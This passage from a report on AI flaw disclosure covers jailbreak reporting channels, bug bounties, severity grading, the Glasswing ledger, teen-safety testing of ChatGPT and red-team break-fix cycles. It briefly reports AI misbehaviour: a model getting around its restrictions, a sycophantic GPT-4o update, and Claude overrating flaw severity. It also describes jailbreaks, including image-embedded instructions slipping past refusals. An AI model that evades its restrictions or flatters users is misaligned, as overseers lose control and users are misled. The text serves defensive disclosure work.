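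These deadlines can change. Anthropic may give maintainers who are making progress another 14 days, and it generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. CERT/CC also lists reasons to hold back publication, such as when a vendor is still working on a fix in good faith or when a flaw threatens safety-critical systems.

### Whether deadlines speed up repair

The best evidence comes from an old study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), which combined records from CERT/CC and another security database. The study found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that immediate publication brought patches forward by almost 29 days. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, possibly because CERT/CC had better contacts at the vendors, although it may also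 have received the more important flaws.

The study supports the idea that publication puts useful pressure on vendors. It does not show that 30 days works better than 90, and a faster patch does not always mean less harm. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an analysis by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute of 473 flaws. When someone published working attack code before a patch existed, attackers got a head start, and companies showed no more urgency in fixing the flaw. The sample includes only flaws that attackers had used, so it leaves out any early releases that did no damage.

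The two results are compatible because a deadline puts pressure on the vendor before anything is public, whereas releasing attack code early exposes users who cannot yet protect themselves. The evidence therefore favours announcing a deadline in advance and withholding the details of the attack until users have had time to install the patch.

### Finding somewhere to send a report

AI companies were slow to set up formal processes for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. In August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported that no technology company had one. Anthropic was then starting to test one, by invitation only.

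Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reported in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they had, which covered conventional security problems such as access to other users' accounts.

SpaceXAI's programme directs reports about its models to a safety email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automatic reply. Somebody may have read the message and acted on it, but a researcher who hears nothing cannot tell whether to wait, try again or warn someone else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of legal liability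 explains some of this silence.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google as saying that it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google relies instead on feedback buttons and forms inside the product. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they found no way to describe a method of attack rather than a single bad answer, and no promise of a response. They also dispute Google's reason, because some techniques let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google has a point, since a developer can often block one reported attack quickly but may need much longer to make a model resist its variants. That justifies a longer deadline, but it doesn't explain why researchers should have nowhere to send the details.

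Both authors have a stake in the issue. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and his complaint is partly about how his own report was treated. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. The two propose a new body that would hire outside specialists to check reports. Anyone can check their claims about which channels exist, but their account of the companies' motives is harder to verify.

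In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. They also found that many AI researchers did not know which systems existed, including those run by OpenAI and Anthropic, or which one to use for a particular flaw.

Some of the same researchers had proposed remedies in 2025 in a paper with 34 authors. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise its three main proposals:

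- Researchers should describe flaws in a standard report.
- Developers should run disclosure programmes that cover safety as well as security, and should protect researchers who use them.
- A new coordination centre should pass each report to every company it affects.

Outside researchers need legal protection because ordinary testing can break a product's terms of service. These terms often forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, which, read strictly, could include sending a chatbot thousands of test questions. Longpre and Appel want developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. The promise would not protect someone who broke those rules and later claimed to have been doing research.

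### Checking a fault that comes and goes

After receiving a report, the developer has to confirm it, which is harder for a model than for conventional software because a model's answers vary. The standard report that Longpre and Appel describe therefore includes how often the bad answer appears, along with the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the answer and the policy it breaks.

If a chatbot answers a certain kind of request dangerously 2% of the time, a developer who tries it 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may close the report as unconfirmed. The developer would need about 150 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. A researcher who reports six bad answers in 300 attempts gives the developer a rough idea of how many tries are needed.

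The developer also needs to know which product to look at. Claude, for example, comes in several model families, versions and modes, and people use it on Anthropic's website, in other companies' products or by connecting their own software. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found that most reporting forms either have a field only for the model's name or provide an open text box for the other details.

After a repair, even 150 more tries without a bad answer would not show that the fault is gone, and it can come back in the next model. A software vendor can usually say that a particular version contains the patch, but for a model fault, "fixed" should mean that the rate of bad answers was below a stated level in a stated version on a stated test. A disclosure agreement that omits this definition makes it more likely that the parties will disagree about whether the researcher may publish.

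### Who decides how serious a flaw is

Developers that pay for jailbreaks also grade them. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards, but judges entries by its "sole criteria and discretion", using an internal scoring guide. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to underrate jailbreaks, since a serious one undermines their safety claims. In Gleave's experience, developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are and decide for themselves when to fix them.

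People who find flaws can also misjudge their severity, usually by overrating it. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for software flaws that Claude found. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two grades, while the software's maintainers put 51.3% there. The maintainers know more about how people use their software, but they also have to fix the flaws, so neither set of ratings is a neutral standard.

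Software vendors also commonly grade the severity of flaws reported in their own products. When Anthropic reports a flaw to someone else, it generally accepts the maintainer's view of the severity. But a researcher who disagrees with a software vendor can usually publish the finding eventually and let others judge. If both the scoring guide and the finding are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the grade was fair.

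Anthropic has drafted a public scale for one type of jailbreak, those that unlock help with cyberattacks. According to Quartz (2026), it is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft that Anthropic published runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The level depends on four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
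- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

The first score works like the uplift measure described earlier, and if it is zero, so is the overall level. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, but it would rate 0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

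Anthropic can raise the calculated level but not lower it. This stops a company from overruling an inconvenient result, although its staff may still choose the four scores that produce it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and it would publish how often it did so.

### When discovery outruns repair

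A confirmed and graded flaw remains a risk until somebody repairs it, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how large the gap between confirmation and repair can become. Since April 2026, the project has given selected organisations access to powerful models for finding flaws in important software, and Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself. The flaws are in ordinary software rather than AI models, but the project is useful here because Anthropic keeps a public ledger of its open-source findings.

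The security firm VulnCheck has followed the ledger since it opened. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the firm's breakdown of the ledger's 7,349 entries as of 2 November.

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
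| Withdrawn | 419 |

Maintainers had therefore received 5,083 reports that still counted, and the ledger marked about 4% of them as fixed.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) unfairly makes the project look worse by comparing its 217 fixes with all 37,966 of its findings. Anthropic (2026) defines the larger figure as every possible flaw that Claude flagged before anyone had checked it, so most never reached anyone who could fix them. VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real, given the number of duplicates. But that percentage covers only findings that outside firms have reviewed, and it counts duplicates as real. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, also concludes that part of the criticism is sound and part rests on a misreading.

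Even the 4% figure is probably too low. In September, Anthropic's summary page listed 421 patched flaws while the ledger listed 202, and VulnCheck itself has traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic. Many of the reports are also recent. The number awaiting repair rose from 2,096 to 4,866 between early September and early November, so a large share of maintainers may still have been within their 90 days.

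But the ledger gained only 15 fixes in those eight weeks. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take about 50 years, so either the ledger is missing many fixes or maintainers have almost stopped making them. Even if the true number of fixes were twice as high, more than nine in ten reported flaws would remain unfixed. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and is openly sceptical of the project, but its basic point still holds after these corrections.

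Checking reports was the first bottleneck. In October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed about 6,000 by hand. It released a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, and sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. This gets reports out sooner but gives maintainers more to check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he assessed, 19 were not security flaws, six were of low severity and nine were still undecided. Maintainers also receive AI-written reports from many other sources, and Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) describes a flood of worthless ones.

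Large companies seem to have coped better. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was repairing flaws several times faster than before. KIberblick notes that the ledger doesn't include such repairs by companies to their own software. Unlike many open-source projects, these companies can assign paid engineers to code they control.

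AI developers that make it easier to report faults also need enough staff to fix them. Otherwise, extra reports help only if they include more serious faults and the company fixes those first.

### Confidentiality agreements

Researchers' freedom to publish depends on the programme's terms, which can vary within one company. Anthropic says its ordinary security bounty supports researchers' right to publish, but its bounty for biological jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose a jailbreak without its agreement, even after the jailbreak has been fixed. The confidentiality terms of OpenAI's equivalent bounty cover all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who quote both sets of terms, object that these restrictions can last indefinitely. Developers with such terms face no deadline, whereas Anthropic will soon set one of 30 or 45 days for the maintainers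 of other people's software.

There are good reasons for some secrecy. A jailbreak that one developer has fixed may still work on another's model, and instructions for making a weapon remain dangerous after the model has stopped giving them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but they would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. This seems a sensible compromise, because the public could learn that a safeguard had failed and how long the repair took without attackers learning how to repeat the attack.

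Anthropic already runs one programme on more open terms. In mid-2026, the US government cut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, reportedly because of a jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks. When the model returned, Anthropic invited researchers to report similar jailbreaks. Anyone can take part without signing a confidentiality agreement. Participants can publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and can tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. The programme pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks in that model.

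Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute Anthropic's openness to outside pressure rather than to the nature of the risk. The timing supports them, but Anthropic may have accepted more openness for cyber jailbreaks partly because a leak would do less lasting damage. If a jailbroken model finds a software flaw, the vendor can patch it, but no comparable patch exists for instructions on making a biological weapon.

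### One fault, several companies

The same jailbreak may work on models from several developers, which makes publication harder to time. If the researcher publishes once one developer has repaired its model, users of the other models are still exposed. If the researcher waits for the slowest developer, the developers don't have much reason to hurry. A coordinator can tell all of them at once and set a single publication date.

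Researchers who find a weakness in one developer's model usually have to tell other developers about it themselves. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have agreed to exchange such information, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to be able to see how much they exchange. Researchers bound by a confidentiality agreement may also be unsure whether they are allowed to tell a second developer.

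*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) presents FLARE-AI, a free, open-source form for reporting AI flaws, released on 1 July 2026. It is intended to let one report reach everyone who needs it. Users first indicate whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form directs anyone reporting such material to the proper authorities, because even holding the evidence may be illegal. Other reports require only six answers, though users can give up to 30 to add detail. The form then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests developers, security agencies and databases to send it to.

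One of the recipients is CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University, its experts review what they receive and, if it seems warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. This arrangement is close to the coordination centre that the 2025 paper proposed, and it uses an organisation with decades of experience.

At its launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered flaw reports to only a few organisations. Its designers consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had security researchers try it on real flaws. They have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or gets flaws fixed faster. It should save time, since Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. But it cannot make developers respond, and if it also makes poor reports easier to send, recipients will have more to sort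 through.

### Going public about ChatGPT for Teens

Some testers publish their results instead of submitting them through a developer's reporting channel. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, did this with ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) is based on more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the launch and half from after. It rates ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. Bonifacic (2026) reported the rating on 8 October in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

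Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The share of answers to these prompts that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% before the teen features launched to 23% afterward, while the share that encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen features did not necessarily cause either change. Whatever the cause, it is a problem that 26% of the answers after the launch offered no hotline, professional or medical resource.

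The testers also examined the alerts that OpenAI sends to parents. They linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parent accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders explicitly, in some cases for an hour, but no alerts arrived. In longer testing on an older account, two alerts arrived within an hour of the relevant conversations, faster than before the launch.

Common Sense Media showed OpenAI a draft before publication so that OpenAI could correct errors. OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts, and it updated a help article to say so. Some of the testers' accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and Common Sense Media stood by its interpretation. It does not say how many accounts were in each group, so it is hard to judge how strong the test is.

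The tests led to a documented change in the help article, which came from the private review, before any publicity. The change disclosed a gap in the protection to parents but did not close it. Linking later product changes to publicity would be harder, because OpenAI updates ChatGPT often and others are also pressing it to protect teenagers. OpenAI added protections for teenagers in the year after Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT "High Risk" in October 2025, but the timing does not show that the rating caused them. Running the same 201 prompts on a later version would show whether the answers had improved, but not why.

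Publicity can protect people even if the developer does nothing, because parents who read the results can stop relying on the alerts. Publishing also carried little risk, since a missing hotline number is not an attack others could copy. The usual reason for keeping a finding private for a long time is therefore much weaker here than for a jailbreak.

Publicity may still be a poor way to get a particular problem fixed. Common Sense Media's first recommendation is that OpenAI turn off teenagers' access until independent tests show that the protections work, which would be costly for the company. It also recommends that each alert give the time of the conversation that triggered it. OpenAI could make that change far more easily, and any parent who received an alert could see whether it had.

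## Methods that speed uptake inside organisations

Outsiders can press a company to fix a fault, but its staff still have to plan, build and ship the fix. Medicine has the best evidence on how to get such work done, because researchers have tested many implementation strategies (actions meant to increase uptake) in trials. They apply a strategy to some doctors or clinics but not others, then compare how often each group follows the recommended practice.

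### Four strategies tested in medicine

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has combined the results for four common strategies. Its 2026 review *Audit and feedback* covers the strategy with the most trials, measuring a professional's work against a standard and showing them the result. *Educational outreach visits to change health care professional care for patients* covers the use of a trained person who visits clinicians at work and suggests changes. *Are local opinion leaders effective in promoting best practice of healthcare professionals* covers trusted colleagues who teach and persuade the others. Two reviews cover reminders, which prompt a clinician at the moment of decision: *On screen point of care computer reminders to improve care and health* and *The effect of manually-generated reminders delivered to providers on paper*.

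The gains in the table are percentage points, added to the share of cases in which clinicians did what the guidelines recommend.

| Strategy | Studies | Median gain | Middle half of results | Evidence up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and feedback | 292 | 2.7 | 0.0 to 8.6 | June 2020 |
| Educational visits | 69 | 5.6 | 3.0 to 9.0 | March 2007 |
| Local opinion leaders | 24 | 10.8 | 3.5 to 14.6 | July 2018 |
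| Reminders on screen | 28 | 4.2 | 0.8 to 18.8 | July 2008 |
| Reminders on paper | 63 | 8.5 | 2.5 to 20.6 | December 2018 |

Suppose that 60 of every 100 patients who need a drug get it. Educational visits with the median effect would raise this by 5.6, to about 66. If the drug prevents one death for every 50 people who take it, a health service with 10,000 such patients would treat 560 more of them and prevent about 11 deaths. That gain is worthwhile, but about 34 in 100 patients would still go without the drug.

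For audit and feedback, Cochrane also reports a weighted average improvement of 6.2 points, more than twice the median. The weighted average counts larger studies more heavily, and a few very large gains can raise it without moving the median. The median is a better guide to what an organisation should expect from one attempt. At least a quarter of the results showed no improvement.

The table's figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the trials dealt with different conditions and started from different levels of performance. Paper reminders, for example, did well against usual care but 7.9 points worse than other strategies, such as reminders to patients, in direct comparisons. The review of on-screen reminders is old, but newer software does not seem to have changed the result much. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* cites a 2020 analysis of 122 studies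 in which such systems raised the share of patients getting the desired care by 5.8 points.

Better practice also does not guarantee better health. On-screen reminders improved patients' health by a median of 2.5 points in the eight comparisons that measured it. Only three studies of opinion leaders measured patients' health, and Cochrane considers the effect uncertain.

Feedback was associated with larger gains when it covered an individual's own work rather than a team's, compared that work with top performers' work, came with a plan for improvement, and involved a local colleague the person already knew. Comparing people with the average of their peers made no detectable difference. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller gains, which surprised the reviewers. Most of these patterns come from comparing one trial with another, so other differences between the trials may explain them.

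### Two checklists

Intensive care units in Michigan reported a much larger improvement than any of these medians. Their patients often have a catheter, a tube into a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. The programme promoted five precautions:

- washing hands
- cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine
- covering the patient and staff with full sterile barriers
- preferring the vein under the collarbone
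- removing catheters that patients no longer need

A few years later, hospitals in Ontario adopted a surgical checklist from the World Health Organization. It has 19 items, which the team goes through before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before leaving the operating room. In an earlier study of eight hospitals around the world, the death rate had fallen from 1.5% to 0.8% after they introduced it.

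| | Michigan | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 103 intensive care units that agreed to take part | 101 hospitals, under a policy that encouraged all to adopt |
| Design | Before and after, with no control group | Before and after, with no control group |
| Follow-up | Up to 18 months | 3 months |
| Harm before | 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days | 0.71% of patients died, 3.86% had complications |
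| Harm after | 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days | 0.65% of patients died, 3.82% had complications |

A thousand catheter-days could be 100 patients with a catheter for ten days each. At the Michigan rates, such a group would have had about eight infections before the programme and one or two after. The average rate fell by 82%, but *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (2006) estimates a 66% reduction using a statistical model of all the units' results. The median unit's rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. That starting rate was well below the average of about eight, so a minority of units with very high rates accounted for much of the original average.

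Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, according to *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). The checklist may still have helped. The result for deaths is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of dying to a 3% rise, and the small observed fall, if real, amounted to about 64 deaths avoided in three months. But the data make a halving of deaths, like the one in the eight-hospital study, very unlikely.

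### Why the results differed

*Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) describes how Michigan supplemented its checklist with six weeks of telephone coaching, statewide workshops every six months, a dedicated trolley for inserting catheters, and a programme to change how staff dealt with safety problems. Units could also see how their infection rates compared with others'. One theory that researchers developed afterwards is that staff came to see infections as a problem they could solve, and that no unit wanted to lag behind the rest.

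Michigan and Ontario also measured different things. The Michigan team asked infection specialists from outside the intensive care units to report infections, the harm it wanted to prevent. From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used the checklist. A coordinator, often a nurse in the operating room, recorded whether the surgical team had completed it. Nearly all of the 97 large community hospitals reported using the checklist 99% or 100% of the time in early 2013, according to *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014). A hospital could reach that figure even if its surgical teams rushed through the items without listening.

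Critics of the Ontario study blamed poor implementation, suggesting that hospitals overstated their use of the checklist, that surgical teams adopted it grudgingly, and that three months was too short. Leape, who wrote a commentary on the study, told Newsday that hospitals need a culture change and that their leaders have to drive it. Urbach and colleagues, who carried out the study, object that few critics considered whether the checklist has little effect. Ontario hospitals had long required several of its items, such as confirming the patient's identity, so there was little left to gain from them. Earlier research also suggested that perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of deaths after surgery.

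The critics may be right about some hospitals, but anyone can explain away a disappointing result by saying people did not really try. Urbach and colleagues' explanation has the advantage that it also accounts for part of Michigan's success. All five precautions act directly on infections, and the units with very high rates had plenty of room to improve. Still, the programmes differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

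Some of Michigan's improvement might also have happened without the programme. If infections would have fallen by 40% anyway, from 7.7 to 4.6, the programme would account for only about half of the total drop to 1.4.

The English programme Matching Michigan makes this a realistic concern. More than 200 intensive care units joined it in four groups between 2009 and 2011 and ended with 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, almost exactly Michigan's figure. But units still waiting to join had improved just as fast as those already taking part, and infections caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell at the same rate.

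Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of which took part in the programme. Of those 17, one transformed its practices, five stepped up work they were already doing, and 11 changed little. The health department had promoted almost the same precautions since 2007, and some staff saw the programme as one more order from the government. Organisers stopped the group telephone calls because so few people joined.

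Later studies with control groups suggest that the Michigan programme probably did have an effect, though its size remains uncertain. In a randomised trial elsewhere, hospitals that used the programme improved faster than the general trend. Deaths in hospital also fell more in 95 of the Michigan hospitals than in 364 others in the region, although the difference in deaths within 30 days was not significant.

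The closest AI equivalent of the Ontario policy would be a rule requiring every product team to complete a safety test before launch, with the completion rate as the measure of success. A company could reach 100% without making its product any safer. It would learn more by having someone outside the product team count the harmful answers that users receive.

### Owners and trackers

Most of the strategies AI companies use to turn findings into fixes resemble ones tried in medicine. The comparison is useful but loose, since trials with doctors cannot show how well the same strategy would work among software engineers. Direct evidence is scarce because very few of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed were controlled experiments.

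When every finding has a named owner, that person has to get it fixed or explain why not. When a whole team is responsible, each member can assume that someone else is dealing with it. In medicine, feedback to individuals was associated with larger gains than feedback to teams, which is indirect but encouraging evidence for naming an owner. Microsoft divides work between its red team and its product teams in a way that makes clear which team is responsible for a fix, but not which person.

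The owner of an AI finding should be responsible for getting the fault fixed, and should have enough authority to get engineers' time, or at least quick access to a manager who has that authority. Ontario's surgical checklist had an owner in every operating room, but that person's job was to record whether the team had completed the form.

A tracker is a list of findings that gives the owner, date and status of each. It keeps findings from being lost when people change jobs or a launch takes everyone's attention. An entry should close only when somebody has checked the fix, or when a named person has recorded a reason for not fixing the fault. A review of 162 trials of clinical decision support systems offers some backing for requiring a reason, since the more successful systems tended to make clinicians justify overriding the computer's advice.

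Findings are easier to compare if they are recorded in a standard form. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each of the Microsoft red team's findings by the system tested, the kind of person who might cause the failure, the steps to reproduce it, the underlying weakness, and the resulting harm. The form covers accidents as well as attacks, so it can include a case where a distressed user gets bad advice without trying to trick the model. Listing the weakness separately from the steps helps the system's owner see that blocking one prompt may not fix the weakness.

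Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws, described in the previous section, is a documented use of tracking. It showed the size of the backlog but gave maintainers no more time to reduce it. It also seems to have missed some fixes, which suggests that someone has to keep a tracker up to date.

Showing teams their own figures from the tracker is a form of audit and feedback, and the medical trials suggest a gain of a few percentage points. If 40% of serious findings currently lead to a fix, a manager might hope for 43% to 46%. The company could improve its chances by giving each owner their own figures, comparing them with the fastest team instead of the average, and suggesting what to do next. It should also make sure closed entries are properly checked, since owners can improve their figures by closing findings too early.

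### Repeated testing and repair

The people who found a fault are well placed to check the fix, because they know how they caused it and which variations nearly worked. They also have less reason than the product team to accept a partial repair. A good retest includes attacks that were not in the original report. Microsoft's red team found that one model usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when the same kind of instruction appeared inside an image. A retest that used only text would have missed this fault.

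Microsoft repeated this process in rounds when it trained its Phi-3 models to behave safely. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this a "break-fix cycle", in which testers attack the model, developers reduce the faults, and the testers attack again until the model withstands a wide range of attacks. The team's free tool, PyRIT, reduces the work because it can generate variations of a prompt, send them in large numbers and score the answers. The results also give an estimate of how often a failure occurs. Specialists still have to judge answers in fields such as medicine, where a model's judgement is less reliable.

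One round of testing and repair is seldom enough. Suppose a model has 100 faults, and each round finds half of those that remain and repairs four-fifths of the ones it finds. One round leaves 60 faults, and five rounds leave about 8. If one new fault also appears for every ten the team tries to repair, five rounds leave about 12. Progress would probably be slower in practice, because testers find the easiest faults first and miss the kinds they don't look for.

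Partly because of the danger of new faults, Bullwinkel and colleagues think continuous "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work side by side, may do better than a single round of red teaming. They do not expect either method to remove every weakness, and describe the aim as making attacks cost more than they are worth. That aim is sensible for deliberate attacks, but it does not help someone in distress who receives a harmful answer by accident. For that person, how often the product gives bad answers matters more.

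Microsoft's account is good evidence that a large company can work this way. It is weaker evidence that the method produces safer products than the alternatives, because the people who did the work also wrote the account, and they had no comparable model that went through only one round.

A company can turn a safety finding into a permanent test, a set of prompts or simulated tasks that it runs on every later version. Software engineers call this regression testing. OpenAI did something similar after its long-running model got around its restrictions. The test will usually detect that fault if it returns after being repaired, but whether anyone acts on the result depends on who can stop a release.

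Permanent tests need maintenance, because models may learn the questions during training and the staff who understood why a test mattered may leave. Health researchers have paid little attention to keeping good practices going. *Evidence-based intervention sustainability strategies* (Hailemariam, Bustos and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 26 studies of whether public health programmes lasted, and only six reported specific strategies for making them last. Limited funding was a common obstacle. An AI company could help its tests last by running them automatically and giving each one an owner, who would replace questions that had become too familiar.

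### Safety researchers in product teams

A company can also place safety researchers in the teams that build its products. The researchers then hear about plans early, when changes are easiest to make, and can turn a general finding into a requirement that engineers can implement and test. Some of the Chinese organisations that Ren and colleagues studied went further and had the same people attack the system and propose the repairs.

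The closest medical strategy is the use of local opinion leaders, which has the highest median gain in the table. But researchers usually found these leaders by asking clinicians which colleagues they respected. A safety researcher whom managers assign to a product team may not have that respect, at least at first. In the English intensive care programme, a senior nurse said that hearing from another consultant who had made the change had "huge impact". An engineer who once ignored a safety finding and regretted it might persuade other engineers better than a specialist. The trials also don't show what such a person should do day to day, because most of the trial reports describe the leaders' work poorly.

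Researchers who join a product team may come to share its optimism and feel the pressure of its deadlines, and their attacks may become predictable. A company can keep a separate red team for the final tests if it has enough people to staff both teams.

Written guidance can partly substitute for researchers where there are too few of them. Microsoft's red team has been working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress. The guidelines list situations to test, examples of acceptable and risky answers, and possible harms, graded by severity. Product teams could use the same examples to decide what a repaired chatbot should say.

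### Staged release and reviews after incidents

Releasing a safeguard in stages limits the damage if it goes wrong and makes managers more willing to try it. Anthropic, for example, took a cautious first step by running a classifier for a month without letting it affect users. Staging can also show whether the safeguard works. In the English programme, researchers could detect the background fall in infections only because units joined at different times, which let them compare units taking part with those still waiting.

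An AI company can test a safeguard by choosing at random which users get it first, which is much easier than running such a test in a health service. Suppose a chatbot answers badly in 10% of conversations about a crisis, and a new safeguard cuts this to 6%. With about 720 such conversations in each group, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large chatbot may have that many in a day. If the company instead gave the safeguard to everyone and saw the same fall, it could not tell whether the safeguard or a model update that week had caused it.

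A company can produce strong evidence of its own more easily with staged release than with the other practices described here. But a random comparison will not detect an effect on very rare harms, and it measures only what the company decides to count. It would also be wrong to withhold a well-tested repair for a severe fault from half the users just to measure its benefit.

Companies review incidents to find where a safety finding stopped moving through the organisation. A company may need a new test if its testers missed the fault, but another test would add little if they reported it and nobody replied. After reviewing its sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. The change is documented, but OpenAI wrote the review itself and was under heavy public pressure at the time, so it might have made the change without the review.

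Staff are more likely to describe their mistakes if they don't expect punishment. Majumdar and colleagues want red teaming to be free of blame so that people will admit to bad assumptions, and the argument applies at least as strongly to reviews after an incident. Someone should still be responsible for each change a review recommends. The change is itself a finding, so it needs an owner and an entry in the tracker.

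Companies can learn more by reviewing faults before a disaster happens. A review of ten faults that caused no harm, including some the company fixed quickly, would show what usually goes right. It would also be less prone to hindsight bias than a review held after a disaster.

### Automating the search for a fix

The practices above help people act on a finding, but someone still has to work out how to change the model. AI agents may now be able to do much of that work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures in five small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy, and vulnerability to prompt injection and jailbreaks.

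Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. After another model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see one another's results before trying again. They repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

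The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A model whose score rose from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of these shares across three to five tests, so a method that did not improve the score on one of the tests scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

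For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further checks still helped on models up to 4.7 times as large and in nearly all the longer simulated conversations. Using several tests at once was important because when the agents worked on only one, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

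Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, passing it after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well partly by luck. Even so, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting training, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

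In an early test closer to a real product, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it reached 65% on a simulated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version released after full safety training. The best method used only about 2,400 training examples. The result applies only to those ten failures, so it doesn't show that Anthropic could have skipped the rest of its training.

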